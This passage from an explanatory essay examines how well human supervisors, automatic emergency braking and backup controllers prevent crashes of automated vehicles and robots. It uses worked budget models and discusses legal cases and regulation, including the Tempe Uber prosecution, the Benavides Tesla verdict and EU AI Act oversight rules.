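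The result for rear-end crashes is convincing partly because a different method gave a similar result. In 2017, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety compared crashes per insured vehicle and found a 50% reduction for cars with both a collision warning and automatic braking. The systems are also improving. PARTS found a 45.5% reduction for model years 2015 to 2017 and 51.6% for 2021 to 2023, although the report's summary gives 44% and 53%. An earlier PARTS release, MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*, gave 46% and 52%.

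The main weakness is that the PARTS data show whether a car left the factory with a feature, but not whether the feature was switched on. This would normally make a feature look less effective than it is. Two other problems could exaggerate the benefit. Careful drivers may be more likely to own equipped cars, and the adjustments do not account for driving style. Also, if sudden automatic braking causes more cars to be hit from behind, the comparison crash is no longer independent of the feature.

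PARTS could not produce a reliable estimate for fatal crashes alone. It suggests the effect is smaller in the most serious crashes because they more often involve high speed or an impaired driver, as the crash in Philadelphia did.

The result for pedestrians is much weaker and less settled. Cicchino estimated in 2022 that emergency braking with pedestrian detection cut pedestrian crashes by about 27%, three times the PARTS figure, but she found no benefit in the dark on roads without street lights. The two analyses covered different cars and years, so neither estimate can replace the other.

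These figures are also a modest test of the hierarchy of controls. Lane-departure warnings, which leave the correction to the driver, had no significant effect, while adding steering assistance had a small one. That is the predicted order, though the intervals overlap. But emergency braking and steering assistance are both engineering controls, and the estimated effect of braking is about nine times larger, so the type of measure is a poor guide to how much harm it will prevent.

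### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

The supervisor's lapses might be acceptable if partial automation prevented many crashes. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the insurance institute's sister organisation, once thought it might. In an early bulletin on Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, HLDI interpreted lower insurance losses as a sign that the system was preventing crashes, but called for more research into how.

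Later work compared crash rates on different kinds of road. Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less on limited-access highways than those with only simpler features. But they also crashed less on roads with limits of 35 mph or lower, where drivers would rarely have used the system, so something else about the cars or their owners probably explained at least part of the difference. BMW's equivalent system did not significantly reduce crashes beyond what lane-departure prevention achieved alone. IIHS (2024) reported little evidence that such systems prevent collisions, and its president, David Harkey, called partial automation "a convenience feature".

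That claim goes a little further than the data, which cover two manufacturers' older systems and record whether cars had them, not whether drivers used them. The data could have missed a modest benefit or harm. But the PARTS results are consistent with the claim. Cars with lane centring as well as warnings and lane-keeping assistance had 4.4% fewer road-departure crashes than cars with no lane features, no better than the 5.3% reduction for cars with only warnings and lane-keeping assistance.

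Tesla publishes crash rates with and without Autopilot, but these do not isolate Autopilot's effect on safety. *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates* (2023) points out that automatic emergency braking, at least, appears to be active by default in nearly all of the miles driven without Autopilot, so the published rates compare two sets of features. Drivers also tend to use Autopilot on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile with or without it.

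### Backup controllers that override a learned one

Emergency braking usually activates only when a collision is close. Run-time assurance, which Hobbs and colleagues analysed for a neural network flying an aircraft, intervenes earlier. A monitor tests each command to see whether a simple backup could still bring the machine to a safe state if the command ran until the next check. If not, the backup takes over.

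For a warehouse robot whose safe state is standing still, the backup takes over when

distance to obstacle ≤ speed × (time between checks + brake delay) + speed²/(2 × deceleration) + margin.

Suppose the robot moves at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². The monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and the margin for sensor error is 0.2 metres. The robot can travel 0.6 metres before the brakes respond and another 1.0 metre while braking, so the backup takes over when an object is 0.6 + 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.8 metres away. A plain distance sensor can measure this without recognising the object. The backup would therefore stop the robot for a kneeling worker whom the learned model had missed, but also for a carton that the robot was about to steer around. A larger margin increases safety but causes more needless stops.

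The guarantee depends on accurate measurement and on having a safe state to enter. A robot can stop in an aisle, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and an aircraft cannot stop in flight.

The strongest field evidence comes from an automatic system, carried by American F-16 fighters since 2014, that overrides human pilots. It continually predicts the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with a map of the terrain. When that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. The US Air Force credits it with saving at least ten pilots, some of whom had lost consciousness. Flight recordings make each case fairly convincing, but a count of rescues does not give a success rate. Terrain is also much easier to predict than a pedestrian because it does not move. For cars, the closest evidence is Volvo's simulation of how the emergency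 braking that Uber had disabled would have performed in the Tempe crash.

### Why the percentages cannot be ranked

One study measured a 64% fall in escalated alerts and the other a 49% fall in rear-end crashes. Because these are different outcomes, the larger figure is not evidence that alerts work better.

| Measure | What researchers counted | Compared with | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| A class on the system's limits | Collisions with an obstacle on a track | Drivers who read a manual | 76 Volvo employees |
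| Alerts and lockouts | Alerts per 1,000 miles on Autopilot | The same drivers in their first week | 14 volunteers |
| Autopilot recall | Crashes after the update | Nothing | About two million Teslas |
| Emergency braking | Police-reported crashes of one type | Cars without it | Cars from nine manufacturers |
| Partial automation | Crashes and insurance losses | Similar cars without it | Some BMWs and Nissans |
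| No driver | Injury crashes per mile | Human drivers in the same areas | One company's fleet |

Two percentage reductions in crashes may be measured against different totals. If one in five of the crashes a driver causes is a rear-end crash, halving the rear-end crashes cuts the total by only 10%. Waymo's 82% reduction applies to injury crashes of every kind.

The estimates also depend on the car's other driving systems. PARTS measured emergency braking mainly in cars driven by humans, who often fail to brake because they are looking elsewhere. A learned controller would prevent many of those crashes, since adaptive cruise control already slows for the car ahead. The remaining crashes include those in which the sensors did not recognise the obstacle, and emergency braking that relies on the same sensors is likely to miss it too. The 49% estimate therefore may not hold for a car with partial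 automation engaged.

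## Dividing a safety budget

A company dividing its safety budget has to estimate how much harm each measure would prevent in its own system, and at what cost. It cannot copy percentages from studies of other systems. A popular shortcut is to count the causes of past accidents and give the largest share of the budget to the most common one. The best-known count in road safety attributes 94% of crashes to drivers, and people have used it to argue both for driverless cars and against vehicle inspections.

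### What the 94% figure counts

The figure comes from a survey of American crashes between 2005 and 2007. According to NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018), researchers investigated 5,470 crashes at the scene and normally assigned each one a single "critical reason", the immediate reason for the event that led to the impact. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, the vehicle in 2% and the environment in 2%, and recorded the rest as unknown. NHTSA warned that the critical reason is often only the last failure in the causal chain, not the cause of the crash.

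The researchers did not inspect the vehicles in detail, so they mostly found defects that were visible from outside. They also had to choose one critical reason even when several applied. Suppose a driver brakes late in the rain on worn tyres and crashes, and either earlier braking or better tyres would have prevented it. Only the late braking or the worn tyres can be recorded as the critical reason, not both. So although the shares of critical reasons must add up to 100%, the shares of crashes that different measures could prevent can add up to much more.

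People often repeated the 94% figure without the warning. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) reports that they included the US transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, who cited it on television in 2018. NHTSA's website said that human error caused 94% of serious crashes, in a section promoting automated vehicles. Jennifer Homendy of the NTSB called this dangerous, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB’s Homendy Calls DOT’s Serious Crash Stat Misleading*. NHTSA removed the claim from its materials within days, according to Streetsblog's *‘It Ain’t 94 Percent’* (2022).

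Even an accurate count of causes would not determine where to spend safety money. A resident of New Gloucester, Maine, attached the NHTSA fact sheet to testimony for the state legislature and argued that vehicle inspections were a waste because vehicle condition accounted for only 2% of crashes. The conclusion may be right, but it does not follow from the 2%. NHTSA's national estimates attribute about 2,046,000 crashes to drivers and 15,000 to tyres and wheels. With invented success rates, a publicity campaign that prevented 0.5% of the driver-related crashes would prevent about 10,200, while a tyre-pressure sensor that prevented 80% of the tyre-related ones would prevent 12,000. A rare cause can therefore be the better target when it is easy to change.

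### A model of unhandled failures

To compare measures for a supervised controller, a company can estimate how many failures get past every protection:

unhandled failures = hours × controller failures per hour × miss probability × share not caught by automatic backup

The last term covers only the failures that the supervisor has already missed. If there is no backup, it equals 1.

Suppose a fleet operates for 100,000 hours a year and its controller fails once every 100 hours, which makes 1,000 controller failures. Supervisors miss 20% of them and the vehicles have no backup, so 200 failures a year go unhandled. The company can afford one of three measures, all at the same price:

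- A course for supervisors lowers the miss probability from 0.20 to 0.18. That leaves 180 unhandled failures, so the course prevents 20.
- Better training data halves the number of controller failures. If supervisors still miss 20%, this leaves 100 unhandled failures and prevents 100.
- An automatic backup catches half of the failures that supervisors miss, which also prevents 100.

The comparison between better data and the backup depends on two assumptions. The first is that supervisors stay equally alert as failures become rarer, but people miss a larger share of rare events. If the miss probability rises to 0.30, better data leaves 500 × 0.30 = 150 unhandled failures and prevents only 50. At 0.40, it prevents none. The second assumption is that the backup can detect what the controller did not. If it uses the same sensors as the controller and catches only 20% of the failures that supervisors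 miss, it prevents 40.

| Miss probability after better data | Missed failures the backup catches | Prevented by the course | Prevented by better data | Prevented by the backup | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 50% | 20 | 100 | 100 | Data or backup |
| 0.30 | 50% | 20 | 50 | 100 | Backup |
| 0.40 | 50% | 20 | 0 | 100 | Backup |
| 0.20 | 20% | 20 | 100 | 40 | Data |
| 0.30 | 20% | 20 | 50 | 40 | Data |
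| 0.40 | 20% | 20 | 0 | 40 | Backup |

With the weaker backup, better data is the best choice as long as the miss probability stays below 0.32. The worst case for better data, in which halving the failures doubles the miss probability, is probably too pessimistic if only the failure rate changes. For the ideal observer in the earlier signal-detection example, cutting failures from 10% to 5% of approaches raises the miss probability by about a third, from 36% to 47%. A similar rise here would take it from 0.20 to about 0.27, and better data would prevent about 67 failures. A real driver could do worse than the ideal observer, for example by starting to read messages once the car seems trustworthy.

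The benefits of two measures do not simply add up. Once the company has installed a backup that catches half of the missed failures, the course prevents 10 unhandled failures instead of 20, because the backup would have caught the other 10. A company should therefore recalculate the benefit of each remaining measure after every purchase, and check whether supervisors have begun to rely on the backup. If their miss probability rises to 0.25 after they learn about it, 125 failures go unhandled and the backup has prevented 75 instead of 100.

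### Shared causes of failure

A common-cause, or common-mode, failure occurs when one cause defeats several protections. Such failures can make a backup look much better in a test than it is in use.

Suppose 700 of the fleet's 1,000 controller failures happen in good light and 300 in low sun. Supervisors miss 50 of the failures in good light. Glare affects them too, so they miss 150 of the failures in low sun. The backup's camera catches 65% of failures in good light but only 5% in low sun.

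A test on all 1,000 failures would find that the backup catches 470 of them, or 47%. But of the 200 that supervisors miss, it catches only 40, or 20%. The developer needs the 20% figure for the budget, and to estimate it has to test the backup on failures that supervisors missed, or at least in the conditions where they miss the most. A radar that catches 40% of failures in both conditions could be the better purchase despite its lower overall rate, because it would catch 80 of the 200 that supervisors miss.

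Shared causes of failure need not involve sensors. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, which had at least two of every safety system. When cooling water stopped flowing, an emergency supply started automatically, but the water could not get through because staff had accidentally left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. The operators did not notice because of a separate design flaw: the control room had no indicator for the valves' position. Elish describes the result as a common-mode failure.

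Supervisors and vehicles can also depend on the same network. IEEE Spectrum describes a driver caught among 20 Cruise cars that had lost contact with their remote-operations centre. Hiring more remote workers would not have helped those cars, although it would have lowered the miss probability when the network was working.

### Severity, uncertainty and unknown faults

The model counts a dented bumper and a death as one failure each, so a company also has to estimate severity. Suppose 190 of the 200 unhandled failures do $10,000 of harm each and the other ten do $1 million each. The total is $11.9 million a year, and the ten serious failures account for 84% of it. Preventing one serious failure avoids as much harm as preventing 100 minor ones. A lower speed limit might not prevent any failures, but if it made three serious ones minor, it would reduce the harm by almost $3 million a year.

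Safety measures can also cause harm, which the company should subtract from their benefit. An automatic backup may brake when there is no hazard and cause a rear-end crash. NHTSA told Tesla in May 2022 that it had received 758 complaints about unexplained braking in two models, according to IEEE Spectrum. Complaints do not establish how often this happened or whether anyone was hurt, but they show that the calculation should include the harm from needless braking.

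If the company is unsure of the inputs, it can average over their possible values. Suppose it gives a 30% chance that supervisors' miss probability stays at 0.20 after the data improves, a 50% chance that it rises to 0.30 and a 20% chance that it reaches 0.40. Better data then prevents an average of 55 failures a year (0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.2 × 0). If the backup is equally likely to catch 50% or 20% of missed failures, it prevents an average of 70 a year. On these estimates, the company should buy the backup.

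The company might do better to test the backup first. If the test shows that the backup catches 50% of failures, the company buys it and prevents 100 a year. If the backup catches only 20%, the company buys better data and prevents an average of 55. The average across both results is 77.5, which is 7.5 more than without the test. That gain is about a tenth of what the budget would otherwise achieve, so the test is worth buying if it costs less than that.

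The value of finding unknown faults is harder to estimate because the company cannot list them in advance. A crash recorder prevents no failures on the day the company installs it. But suppose there is a 50% chance that the controller has an undiscovered fault that causes 40 unhandled failures a year, and that the recorder would reveal it a year sooner. If the company can correct the fault promptly, the recorder prevents an average of 20 failures, as many as the supervisors' course prevents in a year. A manufacturer that lacks crash data, as Ford did at first after the BlueCruise crashes, has to set its budget without knowing about some of its failures.

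### Whether to fix latent errors first

The rule "fix latent errors first" can't replace much of this arithmetic, because it excludes very little. Gaps in the fleet's training data, the decision to build the vehicles without a backup, and poor preparation of the supervisors are all latent errors, and almost anything a company can pay for in advance corrects one. The rule is useful only if narrowed to "correct the controller before trying to improve the supervisor."

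The best argument for correcting the software rather than training drivers is scale. A software correction costs roughly the same to develop for a thousand cars as for a million, while the cost of a course grows with the number of people who take it. If a correction costs $2 million and a course costs $50 a driver, the course is cheaper for fewer than 40,000 drivers, but for a million drivers it costs $50 million. New owners need the course too, and people who borrow the car will not have taken it. A correction also protects people whose driver is drunk or asleep. Htin argues in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* that because developers can often correct AI systems over a network, without the expense of a physical recall, the law should expect them to act faster.

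That argument depends on the developer knowing what to correct. If one fault causes 300 of the fleet's 1,000 controller failures, removing it prevents 60 unhandled failures a year. But if 400 faults cause 2.5 failures each, removing one prevents only half an unhandled failure a year, and the developer has to find it first. A supervisor or a backup can catch failures whose cause nobody has identified. The difficulty of finding and removing many small faults supports Cummings's complaint that latent errors are hard to mitigate, and it counts against Reason's advice to look for them first.

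Redesign also takes time, even after someone has found the fault. Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board, after ice blocked its airspeed sensors. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall from which they did not recover. Elish notes that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors on this model, but this aircraft still had the old ones. Until they were replaced, the pilots were the main protection against a known fault. Preparing pilots better for that failure might have protected the aircraft sooner than the redesign could.

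The delay can change how measures rank. Suppose better data prevents 100 failures a year but takes 18 months to produce, while the weaker backup prevents 40 a year and is available now. For the first two and a half years, the backup has prevented more failures in total; at that point, each has prevented 100. A company that plans to replace the fleet in two years should buy the backup, and one that will keep it for ten should buy the data. A company that can afford both can use the backup to reduce harm while it waits for the data.

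Correcting the controller first is therefore the better policy when the developer has identified a fault that causes many failures, can test a correction quickly and serves a large fleet. The case is stronger when the supervisor has too little time to intervene, because more attention will not help much. Improving supervision first makes sense when the faults are scattered or unknown, a correction is far off, and a small group of paid supervisors has time to act. Test operators and remote workers often fit that description better than private drivers.

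A company can also operate less, an option this debate tends to leave out. Stopping work in low sun would immediately remove 300 of the fleet's controller failures, including 150 of the 200 unhandled ones. At Three Mile Island, the filters in the water pipes had caused trouble for weeks, but managers chose not to shut down the reactor. Stopping costs money immediately, while part of the harm from continuing may fall on somebody else.

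### Who pays for the harm

In American negligence law, courts can use the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of that harm. Suppose better data costs $3 million and halves both the minor and the serious unhandled failures, preventing about $6 million of harm. Under the formula, the company should buy the data.

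The company's own calculation can differ because victims, supervisors and their insurers bear part of the harm. If the company pays for only a third of it, better data saves the company about $2 million and costs $3 million. The purchase would be profitable only if the company bore at least half of the harm. Htin applies the legal scholar Guido Calabresi's principle that liability should rest with whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. He argues that this is often the developer, who can make a system easier to oversee for all users at once, while each user would have to pay for oversight separately.

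Htin admits that the formula is hard to apply to a neural network, because it is unclear what precaution a reasonable developer would have taken or what it would have cost. Courts may then reason backwards from the accident. He proposes that an unexplained harm should create a presumption of negligence, which a developer could rebut by showing that it followed a recognised risk-management standard. That would encourage documentation, but a company could follow the standard and still leave the fault in place. Developers would have a stronger reason to redesign if they could rebut the presumption only with measured failure rates.

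### The moral crumple zone

Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had limited control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her comparison, the human operator absorbs moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology's reputation.

She finds the pattern in the coverage of both Three Mile Island and Flight 447. Operators at the plant made the accident worse by shutting off pumps after their instruments misled them about how much water was in the system. Newspapers blamed human error, meaning the operators' errors and not the designers'. Aviation rules can have a similar effect. American regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and the certification standards treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the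 specified time to take over. If a bad handover causes an accident, the pilot may be the only part of the system that has officially failed.

Elish does not claim that this happens in every accident. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. Its technicians had no way to know it was malfunctioning, and by the time the press reported the accidents, months of inquiries had already assigned fault to the manufacturer. She is also writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability.

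The concept is most useful for explaining why a company might keep a weak supervisor. A supervisor who catches few failures adds little safety but may still lower the company's share of the blame. In the fleet example, a company that expects to pay for half of the harm has just enough reason to buy better data. If having a supervisor cuts that share to a third, the company loses about $1 million on the same purchase, even though the controller fails as often as before.

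### The prosecution of the Tempe operator

The Uber crash in Tempe only partly fits Elish's concept. The operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe if she had been paying attention, so she had more control than the technicians who used the Therac-25. But Uber had designed her job, and prosecutors charged only her.

The decision about Uber came first. The county attorney in Phoenix had a conflict of interest because his office had worked with the company, so Polk, a prosecutor from another Arizona county, reviewed the case. In a letter of 4 March, she wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She also returned the case for further review of possible charges. She recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat could have seen, because the video probably did not show the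 scene accurately.

Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program on one phone while the television show played on another. That conflicts with the NTSB's account, and because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided between the two accounts. One of her lawyers argued that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car without a second employee. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

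Uber still faced other consequences for the crash. It reached a civil settlement with the victim's family, as Htin notes, and Arizona's governor barred it from testing in the state. These consequences gave it a reason to change its cars and its supervision. The criminal case added little to that incentive because it punished someone who could not rewrite the software or hire a colleague. It may have made other test operators more careful, but the threat of prosecution does little to prevent lapses that people don't notice in themselves.

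### The Benavides verdict

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami divided responsibility for a fatal Tesla crash between the driver and the manufacturer, finding Tesla 33% responsible. The crash happened in the Florida Keys on 25 April 2019, when a man driving a Model S with Autopilot engaged bent down to pick up his phone. The car passed a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The jury awarded about $43 million in compensatory damages and $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026), a Chinese article based on reporting by the American site Electrek.

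On 9 November 2026 Tesla was still asking the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, to vacate the verdict. The company argues that the driver's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side replies that the jury heard enough evidence that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the award, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages.

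Punitive damages greatly increase the incentive to prevent harm. If the $43 million is Tesla's 33% share of the victims' losses, the jury valued those losses at about $130 million, and the whole award is nearly twice that. In the fleet example, a company that paid for harm at that rate would save about $11 million by preventing $6 million of harm, far more than the $3 million cost of better data. But many victims never sue, and many of those who do will settle or lose. The better data would pay for itself only if the company expected awards on this scale for at least about a quarter of the harm.

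The two sides' supporters disagree about how the verdict would affect safety. A manufacturers' association says it would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). Both groups have an interest in the outcome. A manufacturer's response will also depend on which claim survives the appeal. Tesla can change its advertising and warnings if the problem is that it misled drivers, but it has more reason to change the controller, the driver monitoring or the roads where the system works if the car was defective.

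Liability can also discourage automation that would relieve the supervisor. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles*, a law firm's advisory, reports that some carmakers have retreated from Level 3 systems because of the legal risk. At Level 2 the driver must supervise throughout, so the manufacturer has a stronger argument that the driver was at fault. A fully driverless car has no driver to blame. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer or operator when such a car breaks a traffic law, for instance by passing a stopped school bus. The state considers these notices when it decides on permits, so a company can face consequences for a fault before the fault injures anyone.

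### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act creates a duty before an accident rather than a penalty afterwards, but it does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. These dates do not depend on when the technical standards are ready.

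Many of the machines in which supervision matters most fall outside the direct duty. Cars come under separate EU vehicle-approval law. The Omnibus also moved machinery out of the full high-risk regime, and machinery would probably include the warehouse robot that failed to detect a kneeling worker. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* instead obliges the European Commission to write the equivalent requirements into the machinery rules.

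Htin objects that laws of this kind require a human overseer without ensuring that the person can do the job. This is a little unfair to Article 14, which requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, and which names automation bias. The objection will be fair if regulators accept a named overseer and a stop button as sufficient, because a company could then comply by hiring someone who misses 90% of failures. If regulators instead ask for evidence that overseers catch failures in realistic tests, a company with poor results will have to change the overseer's job or the system.

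The transitional rules may discourage redesign in the meantime. A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date comes under these duties only if its developer significantly changes the design afterwards, although systems for public authorities face a later deadline. A company that corrects a serious weakness in 2028 may therefore have to bring the whole system into compliance, while a competitor that leaves its old design alone does not. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who warned that this exemption creates an incentive to release the riskiest systems early.

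Since 2 February 2025, companies that provide or use AI systems have had to support AI literacy among the staff who operate them, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains. For the invented fleet, the law therefore already encourages the supervisors' course, which prevents 20 failures a year. The duties that might favour better data or a backup are still more than a year away.
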